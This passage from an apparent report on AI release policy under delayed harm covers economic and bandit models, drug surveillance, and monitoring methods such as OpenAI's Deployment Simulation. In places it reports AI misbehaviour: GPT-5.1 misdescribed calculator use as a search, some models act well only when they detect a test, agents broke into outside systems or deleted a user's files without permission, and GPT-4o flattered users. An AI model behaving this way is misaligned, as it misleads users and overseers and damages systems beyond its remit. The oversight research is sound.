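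Some deployments are also harder to reverse than others. Developers can withdraw a model that runs on their own servers, but not an open-weight model that people have copied. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that it may be impossible to remove language models from secondary schools, even if they prove to harm learning.

Gans's reversible model assumes that damage ends as soon as adoption does, so it also leaves out lasting harm to people who have already used a product. In the example with a 60% probability of harm, suppose that past use of a harmful AI causes further damage in the second period, equal to a share *h* of the first period's damage. The expected payoff falls from 0.16 to 0.16 − 1.08*h*, so full adoption stops being worthwhile once *h* exceeds about 15%. The lasting harm to a pupil who has missed two years of learning may easily exceed that share, even if the school bans chatbots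 the day it discovers the problem.

Gans does not apply his model to the concentration of economic and political power, because he doubts that learning could do much to guide policy on it. The same doubt applies to the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Neither a laboratory nor a restricted trial could reproduce that loss.

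## What is the best release policy when evidence arrives late?

If nobody reports a slow harm in the two months after a release, the developer has learned almost nothing about whether one is coming. Economists and computer scientists have studied how to act before such evidence arrives. Their advice depends mainly on whether cutting back later would reduce the damage and whether society could recover from a mistake.

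### Two quiet months

Suppose that a developer puts the probability that its model causes a serious harm at 20%. If the model is harmful, somebody recognises the harm after a lag that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of *m* years. After *t* years without any sign of harm, the probability μ should fall to

μe^(−*t*/*m*) / (μe^(−*t*/*m*) + 1 − μ).

The table shows the result for three average lags.

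| Time without a sign of harm | Average lag of 3 weeks | Average lag of 6 months | Average lag of 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4% | 15.2% | 19.5% |
| 1 year | Under 0.1% | 3.3% | 17.0% |
| 5 years | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 8.4% |

Two months without any sign of harm are strong evidence against a harm that usually appears within weeks. If the harm takes five years to appear on average, the same two months lower its probability by only half a percentage point, and it would take about 16 years without any sign of harm to lower it to 1%.

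The exponential distribution also favors the developer, because it implies that some harms appear immediately. DES caused cancer only after 10 years or more, so a decade without cases was no evidence that the drug was safe. If a chatbot's harm took at least two years to appear, the probability would stay at 20% for those two years.

In practice, the developer does not know which kind of harm to expect. Suppose it assigns a 10% probability to a harm with an average lag of three weeks and 10% to one with an average lag of five years. After a year with no sign of harm, the total probability has fallen from 20% to 9.3%. Nearly all of that drop comes from ruling out the quick harm, since the probability of the slow one has fallen only from 10% to 9.3%.

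### When the signal misses the next decision

In Gans's two-period model, any signal of harm arrives before the planner's second decision. The extension below, which is not in his paper, modifies his reversible model so that the signal can arrive after that decision.

Let φ be the probability that full adoption of a harmful AI produces a signal in time for the second decision. The benefit *b*, the damage *d* and the second-period weight δ are as before. If the planner adopts AI everywhere and continues unless she sees a signal, her expected payoff is

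(1 + δ)(*b* − μ*d*) + δμφ(*d* − *b*).

The first term is what she would get by using AI in both periods whatever happened. The second is the gain from learning, which shrinks in proportion to φ. Full early adoption therefore pays as long as the initial probability of harm is no higher than

(1 + δ)*b* / [(1 + δ)*d* − δφ(*d* − *b*)].

With *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and δ = 0.9, this limit is 0.39 if the signal always arrives in time (φ = 1). It falls to 0.27 if the signal arrives in time in a fifth of cases, and to 0.25 if it never does. The last figure is *b*/*d*, the limit for a planner who cannot learn.

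If the signal always arrives in time, a planner who puts the probability of harm at 30% expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second. If the chance of a timely signal is only 20% (φ = 0.2), seeing no signal lowers her estimate of harm to about 25.5%, which is still too high to justify continuing. She therefore stops whether or not she sees a signal, and gains nothing in the second period to offset the first loss.

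In the next table, the second decision comes seven weeks after the first, which is about the median time a model stays at the top of Epoch's index. The other figures are the same.

| Average lag | Chance of a signal within seven weeks | Highest probability of harm at which adoption pays |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 90% | 36.8% |
| 6 months | 24% | 27.3% |
| 5 years | 3% | 25.2% |

A planner can still adopt AI at a 20% probability of harm, because the benefit of 1 exceeds the expected damage of 0.8. But when harms are slow to appear, she can no longer justify a release by what she will learn from it, so its expected benefits alone have to justify it.

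The extension is too pessimistic about late signals. It has only two decisions, so a late signal is worthless in the model. A real developer that misses a signal in week 7 can still act on it in year 3, although by then it will have released many more models.

### A harm that may already be under way

A developer that has made many releases also has to consider whether an earlier one has set off a harm that nobody has noticed. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026, forthcoming in the Review of Economic Studies) analyses this problem. The paper does not discuss AI, and its examples include melting ice sheets, pandemics and carbon budgets.

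They compare the situation to skating on thin ice. The skater enjoys going further out, where the ice is thinner. A crack can form some time before the ice breaks, and the damage depends on how far she is from the shore when it breaks. In the model, she cannot see the crack.

More formally, a planner can raise or lower a stock, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air or the number of infected people. If the stock passes an unknown threshold, it triggers a catastrophe that occurs after a random delay, at a rate of α per year, so the average delay is 1/α years. The planner observes only the catastrophe, so each time she raises the stock to an untried level, she runs an experiment whose result may come much later.

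Earlier economic models mostly assumed one of two extremes. In some, the catastrophe was already on its way, and the planner could only delay it or make it less severe. In others, it struck as soon as the stock passed the threshold, so every level already tried was safe. When there is a delay between passing the threshold and the catastrophe, the planner's situation falls between these extremes, and her past decisions determine where.

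Liski and Salanié call the probability that past experiments have already triggered the catastrophe the "legacy of the past". It equals

π = *A* / (*A* + 1 − *F*).

Here *F* is the planner's initial probability that the threshold lies below the highest level tried so far. *A* is the part of *F* that the absence of a catastrophe has not yet ruled out. To calculate *A*, the planner multiplies the initial probability for each level she has tried by e^(−α*s*), where *s* is the number of years since the stock first passed that level, and adds up the results.

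An invented example shows why the speed of past experiments matters. Suppose two developers have each just taken their tenth step up in capability. Each step had a 2% initial chance of triggering a catastrophe, and the average delay is five years. One developer took a step every year, and the other took one every seven weeks.

| | One step a year | One step every seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy just after the tenth step | 10.7% | 18.2% |
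| Legacy after a two-year pause | 7.4% | 13.0% |

Both developers reached the same level through equally risky steps, but the faster one has more reason to worry because there has been less time for a catastrophe to become apparent. It would have to pause for about three years before its legacy was as low as the slower developer's is now.

### Pressing on or pulling back

The best policy depends on two levels, which Liski and Salanié call *Q*ᴱ and *Q*ᴰ. *Q*ᴱ is the level at which the planner would stop experimenting if she knew that she had not triggered anything so far. *Q*ᴰ is the level she would want to be at when a catastrophe struck, if she knew that one was coming.

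If *Q*ᴰ is higher than *Q*ᴱ, cutting back does little to reduce the damage. A planner who starts below both levels should then keep raising the stock, or hold it steady, and never lower it. She stops at a level *Q* where

*v*(*Q*) = [α / (α + ρ)] × [(1 − π)*h*(*Q*)*D*(*Q*) + π*D*′(*Q*)].

The left side is the gain from raising the stock slightly and then holding it there. On the right, ρ is her yearly discount rate. *D* is the damage from a catastrophe, and *h* is the chance, per unit of increase, of triggering one if she has not done so already. *D*′ is the extra damage that one more unit of stock would cause if a catastrophe is already coming. The legacy π sets the weight on each danger.

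In this case, a higher legacy leads the planner to experiment more. She expects to lose everything soon and can do little about it, so she takes the benefits while she can. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. In their simulated pandemic, too many infections may cause the health system to collapse. Starting from an infection level of 32, the planner would let it rise to 50 if the legacy were zero and to 110 if she were certain a collapse was coming. In one of their carbon examples, a planner whose legacy exceeds a critical value never stops emitting, which makes the catastrophe certain.

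This fatalism depends on there being only one possible catastrophe, so that once the planner has triggered it, further experiments cannot trigger another. When there are several separate dangers, damage from one does not justify risking another. For example, an AI developer that suspects its chatbot has already made some users dependent could still do new harm by releasing a system that could help terrorists.

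If *Q*ᴰ is lower than *Q*ᴱ, cutting back greatly reduces the damage, so a planner with a high enough legacy should instead lower the stock at once and wait. While she waits, she tries nothing new, so each year without a catastrophe lowers the legacy. Eventually the legacy is low enough for her to raise the stock again. If her previous record was below *Q*ᴱ, she raises the stock past it, experimenting again until she reaches *Q*ᴱ. If her record was already above *Q*ᴱ, she returns to it and stays there. These results cover policies under which she never becomes certain to trigger the catastrophe.

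This is why experimentation can stop and later resume without any change in the planner's goals or new discovery about the threshold. In a second pandemic simulation, Liski and Salanié start from an infection level of 230 and give the planner a legacy of 10%, 50% or 90%. In all three cases she imposes a complete lockdown, which lasts longer when the legacy is higher, and eventually allows infections to return to 230.

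In another carbon example, the planner compares the benefit of one more unit of stock with the extra damage it would do. Suppose a unit brings a benefit of 1 and, if a catastrophe is coming, adds 8 to the damage after discounting. She should cut back if the legacy is above 1/8, or 12.5%, and otherwise stay where she is. If both developers in the table have already gone beyond *Q*ᴱ, the fast one should cut back after its tenth step and the slow one should not, although both are at the same level.

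Liski and Salanié suggest that different beliefs about the legacy could explain why Sweden's Covid-19 policies were more lenient than Finland's and Norway's. Sweden's state epidemiologist argued that nobody could contain the virus and that lockdowns would only delay its spread. The comparison fits their theorems imperfectly, because a higher legacy makes a planner bolder only in the first case, where nobody should ever push infections down. The countries may instead have disagreed about whether suppression would work.

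### Why delay can favour experimenting

Delay also makes the damage from each experiment count for less today. The factor α / (α + ρ) in the stopping rule converts future damage into its present value. If society discounts the future at 4% a year, the factor is 1 when the catastrophe strikes immediately, 0.83 with an average delay of 5 years and 0.33 with an average delay of 50 years. The planner gets the benefits now and suffers the damage later, so she has a reason to go further than she would without a delay.

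The factor also depends on who decides. When the average delay is five years, a company that discounts the future at 20% a year multiplies the damage by 0.5, while society multiplies it by 0.83. So even if the company eventually had to pay for all the damage, it would experiment more than society would want.

The argument applies only to latency. In Liski and Salanié's model, nobody suffers until the catastrophe occurs, and everybody recognises it immediately. During a recognition delay, people are already being harmed but nobody has identified the cause, so the planner remains ignorant but has no reason to discount the harm as a future one.

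### What the stock would be in AI

The obvious candidate for the stock is the capability of the most capable model in use. A release tries a new level only if the model is more capable than every earlier one, so a cheaper version of an existing flagship adds nothing to the legacy. This seems reasonable for dangerous abilities such as hacking, because there may be a threshold beyond which a model can do something that nobody is prepared for, and the consequences may take time to appear.

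For dependence and loss of skill, the stock would be how much people rely on AI, for example the share of schoolwork or office work they give it. Reliance can reach untested levels even if developers release nothing new, so pausing releases would not be enough to limit it. The same is true of the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The choice between the two policies depends on whether cutting back would help. If withdrawing a model stops the harm, the cautious policy applies and the developer should sometimes cut back. If people have copied the weights, or the harm comes from years of past use, the fatalistic policy fits better. A developer can therefore limit the damage, and give itself a reason to be careful, by keeping its models easy to withdraw and discouraging customers from depending on any one of them.

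Nobody has estimated the quantities this model needs for AI. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide and use physics to judge where thresholds may lie, but an AI developer would have to guess the probability attached to each step, and a different guess could reverse the model's recommendation. The model is more useful for comparing fast and slow climbs, because a faster climb leaves a higher legacy whatever that probability is, provided the steps and the delay are otherwise the same.

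### Regret and delayed feedback

Computer scientists have studied delayed feedback in multi-armed bandit problems. In these problems, a learner chooses repeatedly from the same options and can find out each option's average reward only by trying it.

Regret measures performance as the total reward lost by not choosing the best option every time. If one treatment cures 60% of patients and another cures 50%, a doctor's expected regret rises by 0.1 each time she gives the worse one. A good algorithm tries both for a while and then mostly uses the better one, so that regret per patient approaches zero.

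*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that delay adds a limited amount to the total regret if each option's chances of success stay the same. Its method runs an ordinary algorithm inside an outer one that keeps a queue of results for each option. When the inner algorithm chooses an option, it takes a waiting result from that option's queue. If the queue is empty, the outer algorithm repeats the option until a result arrives. The learner may therefore use a bad option too often, but the number of extra uses cannot exceed the largest number of results that were outstanding at once. With the two treatments, a constant delay of 99 patients adds at most 99 × 0.1 = 9.9 to the regret.

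The cost is higher if the learner cannot assume that the chances stay the same. In that case, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of the algorithm in turn, so that each copy has its last result before it has to choose again. A delay of 99 rounds requires 100 copies, and each learns from only a hundredth of the rounds. If regret without delay is at most √*n* after *n* rounds, the limit with delay is

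100 × √(*n*/100) = 10√*n*.

Delay multiplied the limit by ten instead of adding a fixed amount to it. AI deployment is probably closer to this harder case, because users, rival products and the world around them all change between releases.

In both cases, the important quantity is the number of outstanding results. A developer that releases a model every seven weeks and learns about a slow harm after two years is always waiting for results on about 15 models. In ten years it makes only about 74 releases. An advertiser can ignore a delay of 15 rounds because it shows millions of advertisements, but for the developer 15 rounds are a fifth of the decade's decisions.

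Good and bad results may also arrive at different speeds. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki et al., 2021) gives the example of clinical trials, where some side effects take longer to appear than others. Suppose that 90% of a chatbot's users benefit immediately and 10% come to harm after two years. For the first two years, every result the developer receives is good, and signing up more users only makes the developer more confident in the false conclusion that the chatbot is harmless.

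Lancewicki and colleagues deal with this by widening the margin of error to allow for what the missing results might be. The learner then has to wait much longer. If the delay is unrelated to the outcome, the extra regret depends roughly on the median delay, the time by which half the results are in. If they are related, the learner needs almost all the results, or 97.5% of them when the options' average rewards differ by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With exponential delays averaging five years, half the results arrive within 3.5 years, but it takes 18.4 years for 97.5% to arrive. Lancewicki and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

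### Feedback without a label

All these methods require knowing which choice produced each result. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studies learning without that information. In each round, the learner sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive, not how many there are or which past choices produced them. One of the paper's examples is a patient whose health changes after several treatments. The same problem arises when someone becomes ill after talking to ten versions of a chatbot.

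Pike-Burke and colleagues' solution is an algorithm that rarely switches between options. It uses one option for a long stretch, so that most of the rewards arriving in that stretch belong to it. It then does the same with the others, drops any option that is clearly worse, and starts a new phase with longer stretches. Some versions also discard the results from a period between phases, when rewards from earlier choices are still arriving. To choose the length of the stretches, the learner has to know the average delay or an upper limit on it. With that knowledge and some conditions on how much delays vary, they found that losing the labels that link rewards to choices hardly increases the worst-case regret.

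This is encouraging in theory, but hard to apply to AI. Under the simplest bound, rewards from one stretch that arrive during another can distort an option's estimated average by up to the average delay divided by the length of the stretch. With an average delay of two years, keeping the distortion below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 would require using the same model for 20 years. More careful methods need less time, but the approach relies on switching rarely, and developers replace their flagship models every 6 to 11 weeks.

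Pike-Burke and colleagues also write that assigning credit would be "hopeless" for a learner that only watched and had no other information about what produced the results. A developer that logged which versions each person used would have labelled feedback and could switch versions more often, although the labels would not make the harm appear sooner.

### Mistakes that cannot be repeated

These guarantees apply when the loss in each round is limited and the learner can try again. Pike-Burke and colleagues, for example, assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Any number of early mistakes then becomes negligible when averaged over enough later rounds, but a developer cannot offset a death or a catastrophe this way.

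*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) treats the reward in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiplies these chances instead of adding them. This makes small risks matter much more. An average loss of 0.01 per round would be excellent in an ordinary bandit problem, but if that loss is a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through 100 rounds is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If 15 results were always outstanding, the developer would have a 14% chance of causing a catastrophe before it learned the result of its first release.

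A later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), explains why no algorithm can solve the problem without extra assumptions. In its example, one action leads to high rewards forever (Heaven) and another leads to low rewards forever (Hell). A learner that knows nothing about the two actions cannot find out which is which without risking Hell, and if it ends up there, it cannot go back and use what it has learned.

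Some researchers avoid this difficulty by judging the learner only on how well it does after its mistakes. By that standard, a learner in Hell counts as successful, because every action there is equally bad. A developer that judged itself only on how well it responded after a harm came to light would be using a similar standard.

In both papers, the learner acts by itself in familiar situations and, in unfamiliar ones, asks a mentor who already knows what to do. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues show that in general the learner must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, both the learner's errors and the rate at which it asks can fall towards zero. The 2025 paper extends this result to learners that must also earn high rewards, provided that what they learn in one situation carries over to similar ones.

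This could work for an AI surgeon supervised by a human doctor, an example from the 2025 paper. It is less helpful for deciding whether to release a model that may cause a slow harm. The mentor has to give the right answer before the learner acts, and nobody knows the right answer when the harm is unknown and takes years to appear.

### How people learn under delay

The mathematical models assume that the decision-maker draws the right conclusions from the evidence. Experiments suggest that people often do not, even when every mistake is reversible.

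*Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* describes an experiment in which 249 people ran a simulated service company. They played four rounds of 24 quarters each, setting employees' pay and the structure of the work every quarter. Two strategies worked reasonably well. In the "Low Road", the company kept labour costs down and saw results quickly. In the "High Road", it invested in capable employees, which reduced profits at first but eventually made the company 50% more profitable. The researchers paid participants to find the strategy with the best long-term results, and randomly assigned them to short or long delays and to steady or noisy profits.

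People who faced longer delays chose strategies closer to the Low Road and earned less. Random noise in the results also hurt performance when delays were short, but made little difference when they were long. The effect of delay was statistically clear, but all the measured factors together explained only 7% of the variation in performance.

Earlier theoretical work, including *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, 2009), suggested that delay hinders learning. It was less clear whether people fail at problems with delayed feedback because the problems are hard for anyone or because people reason badly about them. *What makes dynamic strategic problems difficult?* (Rahmandad, Denrell and Prelec, 2021) tested these explanations in experiments where decisions affected both immediate payoffs and long-term capabilities, and concluded that poor performance came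 from people's own behavioural difficulties.

AI developers face a similar choice. A more agreeable chatbot can please users within days, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update did in April 2025, while the benefit of a less agreeable one may show only in users' wellbeing years later. Companies may resist the bias better than the participants in the experiment did, because they have analysts and long-term plans. But companies also face pressure from investors and competitors to produce quick results, and many participants chose the strategy with faster results even though they were paid to think about the long term.

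## Can harms be detected sooner?

Developers could keep releasing models every few weeks if they found harms quickly enough. New methods already find some faults within days, or before release. These methods work best on faults that show in a single reply, and none makes a slow harm appear earlier. Drug regulators, who have looked for late harms for much longer and with better records, often still take years to find them.

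### Four years to a drug warning

Most trials behind a US drug approval include fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Fortune (2017). Joseph Ross and his colleagues studied the 222 new drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) later had a safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most serious kind on a drug's label) or an FDA safety announcement. The median time from approval to such an event was 4.2 years.

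Those four years include latency, the recognition delay and the time the FDA took to act, but they leave out harms that came to light after the study ended. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an earlier study in which half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. Over 25 years, a drug had a 20% chance of receiving a boxed warning or leaving the market.

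*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took a safety action on 36 of them, after a median of 2.2 years. This is a shorter time than Ross and his colleagues found, but it doesn't show that the FDA found serious harms faster, because the count includes ordinary additions to a label's list of warnings, which are milder than the events they counted.

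The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck, which made Vioxx, argued that this was because naproxen protected the heart. It withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, more than five years after approval, when a trial against a placebo had also found more heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks are common in older people, so doctors had little reason to suspect a painkiller when a patient had one.

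The health insurer Kaiser Permanente had picked up a signal on Vioxx in its own records from 2001, according to MedShadow, a website about drug side effects. Better detection alone would therefore not have removed the whole delay. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes the time it takes to see an effect from the time institutions take to respond once somebody has verified it. Liu counts only a substantive response, such as a formal review or an enforceable duty, not a public statement. Monitoring shortens the first delay, but it helps with the second only if the evidence is clear enough to end the argument, and the early evidence on Vioxx was not.

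### What Sentinel changed

After several prominent drug withdrawals, including that of Vioxx, Congress passed a law in 2007 that required the FDA to search actively for harms as well as collect reports from doctors and companies. The FDA launched its Sentinel programme the following year. Insurers and hospitals keep their own patient records but store them in a common format, so the FDA can send them all the same query. According to the Sentinel Initiative, these partners could answer within weeks after the programme introduced reusable software in 2012.

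*An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (Sentinel Operations Center, 2025) reports that the system was collecting new data on 128.7 million people by April 2024. From 2022 to 2024, the FDA used it to evaluate 11 safety signals that had come up after approval. For one of these, the FDA had found a published report of a baby whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with a beta-blocker, a type of heart drug. Sentinel data showed how often doctors gave children these drugs and how often low blood sugar followed, and the FDA used this and other evidence to change the labels of all beta-blockers.

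In that example, a doctor raised the suspicion and Sentinel helped to test it. The system can also search for harms that nobody suspects, using software that scans many diagnoses for ones that are unusually common after people start a drug. So far this has mostly turned up side effects already known from trials. The FDA opened investigations into two alerts and closed both at the first stage. Such searches need many new users of a drug (at least 25,000 in the pilot studies), and the pilots left out cancer.

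Slow harms remain difficult to detect even with these records. The Sentinel Operations Center lists 25 safety concerns from 2022 to 2024 that the system could not assess because it could not follow patients for long enough. The Center attributes this largely to cancers, which usually appear long after exposure. Linking more sources of data would help the FDA follow patients for longer, but the agency would still have to wait for the cancers to develop.

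Researchers have compared drugs approved before and after the 2007 law. AJMC, a US publication on managed care, reports that the law made no overall difference to the time before the FDA's first safety action. But among the 91 drugs with an action in their first five years, the median time fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. The researchers warn that they cannot show the law caused this drop. The results may mean that active surveillance speeds up the recognition of harms that appear fairly soon but does little for the rest.

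AI has no equivalent of Sentinel. A pharmacy records each prescription, so the FDA can compare people who took a drug with similar people who did not. A hospital normally has no record of whether a patient uses a chatbot, so the searches at Vanderbilt and in Denmark had to rely on doctors' notes. Linking developers' account records to health records would fix this, but it would combine two very sensitive kinds of data. A partial solution would be to follow Sentinel's approach, in which each organisation keeps its own records and shares only the results.

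### Classifiers on live conversations

Developers have one advantage over drug companies, because they can watch people use the product. They can search messages with a classifier, a program that sorts them into categories, such as those that suggest suicidal thoughts and those that don't. In October 2025, OpenAI used this kind of search to estimate how many users showed signs of psychosis or emotional attachment.

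Classifiers can help developers recognize faults very quickly. Suppose a fault appears in one of every 100,000 messages and an update doubles that rate. In 10 million messages, the number of cases would rise from about 100 to about 200, while chance alone would rarely change it by more than 20. A large developer could notice the increase within a day.

But somebody first has to decide which harms to look for. When OpenAI launched its April 2025 update, it had hundreds of millions of users to observe but no measure of flattery. Classifiers also work only on what people type, and a person who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it.

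Rates of misbehaviour also change for reasons unrelated to the model. OpenAI's researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that the typical variation during one model's time in service was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from changes to the system prompt and other adjustments after release, and some may have come from changes in what people asked. A developer that sees a small increase after a release therefore cannot assume the new model caused it.

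### Replaying old conversations before release

The same researchers were testing a way to find faults before users encounter them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method, called Deployment Simulation. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and deletes the old model's last reply. The new model then writes its own reply. Another model grades these replies for known kinds of misbehaviour and searches them for new ones. If OpenAI releases the new model, it repeats the measurement on that model's conversations with users to check its predictions.

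*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports results for about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 cases per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. For behaviours whose frequency changed substantially, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, were correct in 7 of the 13.

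Deployment Simulation did less well against a simpler forecast for GPT-5.4, which assumed that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Deployment Simulation came closer to the real rate for only 11 of 20 behaviours, and was no better overall on the statistical test the researchers had chosen in advance. It did better on the behaviours that changed most, coming closer for 8 of 11, and these matter most for a decision about release. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, but they had improved the method after the model came out.

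The method can also find faults that nobody has named. GPT-5.1 had a habit of using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit would have revealed the habit before release. However, this is only one example, the fault was fairly common, and they ran the check after the fact. Their worst forecast was for the same habit. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the error to differences between the replay and the real product, some of which they have since fixed.

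Models also seem less able to recognise these replays as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations, it classed 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of conventional tests. This reduces the risk that a model behaves well only because it has detected a test.

An unreleased model that replays an agent's task with real tools could damage the systems it reaches. In the test incidents of 2026, agents broke into outside systems. To avoid this risk, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. When the imitating model could consult the original code and past responses, a third model trying to tell real from simulated work did little better than chance.

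Deployment Simulation can detect faults before users are exposed to them. It would probably have caught the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users if the graders had been looking for flattery, because the fault was visible in single replies to ordinary messages. It is much weaker against rare faults, and OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a chatbot handled a billion messages a day, a fault at that rate would occur 5,000 times a day.

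Replaying conversations is even worse at detecting harm from cumulative exposure. Each replay adds only one reply from the new model to a conversation someone had with the old one, so it can't show how months of using the new model would change that person. A forecast that is typically off by a factor of 1.5 also wouldn't reveal a 1% decline from one release to the next, although some of the error might cancel out if the developer replayed the same conversations through both models.

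Outside researchers can use a rougher version of this method. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data, but still identified the better of two models 64% of the time.

### Simulated long-term users

A developer could try to test a new chatbot on more than single replies by having another model play the user. The simulated user could hold a year's worth of conversations with the chatbot in a day or two, remembering earlier ones and talking about a job, a divorce or a bad night. The developer could then check how the chatbot behaves after a long shared history, for example whether it discourages the user from calling a friend.

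Simulating a year of chatbot use in a day may not reveal harms sooner, because only the chatbot's responses are real. Whether the simulated user becomes lonely depends on what the model playing her has learned from past data about how people become lonely. To find out whether simulated users change as real ones do, researchers would have to follow real users for a year and compare the two groups.

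Simulated users are useful for finding chatbot behaviour that weakens or worsens over time. They can suggest which harms to study in real people, but they cannot show how common those harms will be.

### Reading what users post

People often complain in public before they report a problem. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. The model picked out about 575,000 that described harm or distress connected with AI, then sorted them into 12 categories and 47 subcategories without starting from an existing list of risks.

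Some of the results were missing from the expert lists the researchers compared them with. One subcategory, with about 8,500 posts, was grief over an AI companion that a company had changed or withdrawn. Such posts rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and again in February 2026, when it removed the model permanently. Posts about AI agents acting without permission increased in early 2026, including one by a user whose agent had deleted an entire home directory.

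Rowe and colleagues say that the grief was visible in their data within days, which is plausible. They also say that their method cuts detection time from months to days, but they did not measure this. They collected 18 months of posts and built the categories from all of them, so they already knew what to look for when they plotted the dates. A fair test would run the method week by week, record when it first flagged each harm, and compare that date with the first press report or official warning.

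The search also misclassifies some posts. The researchers checked 50 posts that the model had selected and 50 that it had rejected. Of the selected posts, 35 described an AI harm, and so did one of the rejected posts. The researchers report that the model found 97% of the relevant posts in this sample. But in the full collection it rejected about nine times as many posts as it selected. If one in 50 of all the rejected posts was relevant, the model found about 400,000 relevant posts and missed about 100,000, so it found about 80% of them. That estimate is very uncertain because it depends on one wrongly rejected post.

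A more important limit is that the method finds a harm only if someone feels harmed, blames AI and writes about it. A person grieving over an AI companion meets all three conditions on the day the companion is withdrawn. Someone whom AI has gradually made worse at her job may meet none of them, and the filter would have excluded any post of hers that did not mention an AI tool. The researchers write that the delay in detection depends on when people choose to disclose a harm. They have no category for the concentration of power because too few people posted about it.

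Automated reading can still shorten the time between the first complaints and experts noticing a pattern, which is an important part of the recognition delay. For delusions linked to ChatGPT, this may have taken many months.

### Incident-reporting rules

Laws can shorten a later part of the delay, the time between when a developer discovers a harm and when everyone else learns of it. The main rules set the following deadlines.

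| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law | Normally 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice, most powerful general-purpose models | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
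| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | "Critical safety incidents" | 72 hours |

These deadlines start only when the developer learns of or suspects an incident, so they barely shorten a lag of two years. They could still help other developers, who would otherwise learn of the problem from a lawsuit or a newspaper.

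The American definitions exclude most slow harms, partly because they set a high threshold for a "catastrophic risk". In California, such a risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 500 separate breakdowns over two years, there would be no single incident to report.

The EU's wider definition could cover such a case. But Liu notes that the duties for high-risk systems apply from December 2027 at the earliest. An ordinary chatbot also may not count as high-risk. The code for general-purpose models covers the largest developers' chatbots more directly. Even then, people may not suspect that the model is causing a slow harm until someone compares many users.

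Drug companies must send regulators urgent reports of single cases and periodic summaries of all known side effects. Requiring similar summaries from AI companies would suit slow harms better than a deadline measured in days. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, is a small step in this direction. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A rising count would give outsiders a trend to investigate, though it would not show that chatbots were the cause.

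### Leading indicators

All the methods so far detect something that has already happened, either in real use or in a replay. A leading indicator is an early measurement that people use to predict a later outcome. Doctors measure blood pressure, for example, because it predicts strokes. With a leading indicator for emotional dependence, a developer could change a model during the latency period, before most of the harm occurred.

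Medicine uses such indicators to approve drugs sooner. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* explains that faster routes to approval often allow fewer and shorter trials, which may not measure how patients do in the long run. It also cites studies linking faster approval to more safety problems later, though this could be partly because those drugs treat more serious illnesses.

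The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard warning against trusting an indicator too much. People with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, expecting them to save lives. Researchers tested this on 1,498 patients whose irregular beats had responded to one of two such drugs, encainide or flecainide. They randomly gave each patient either that drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking a drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

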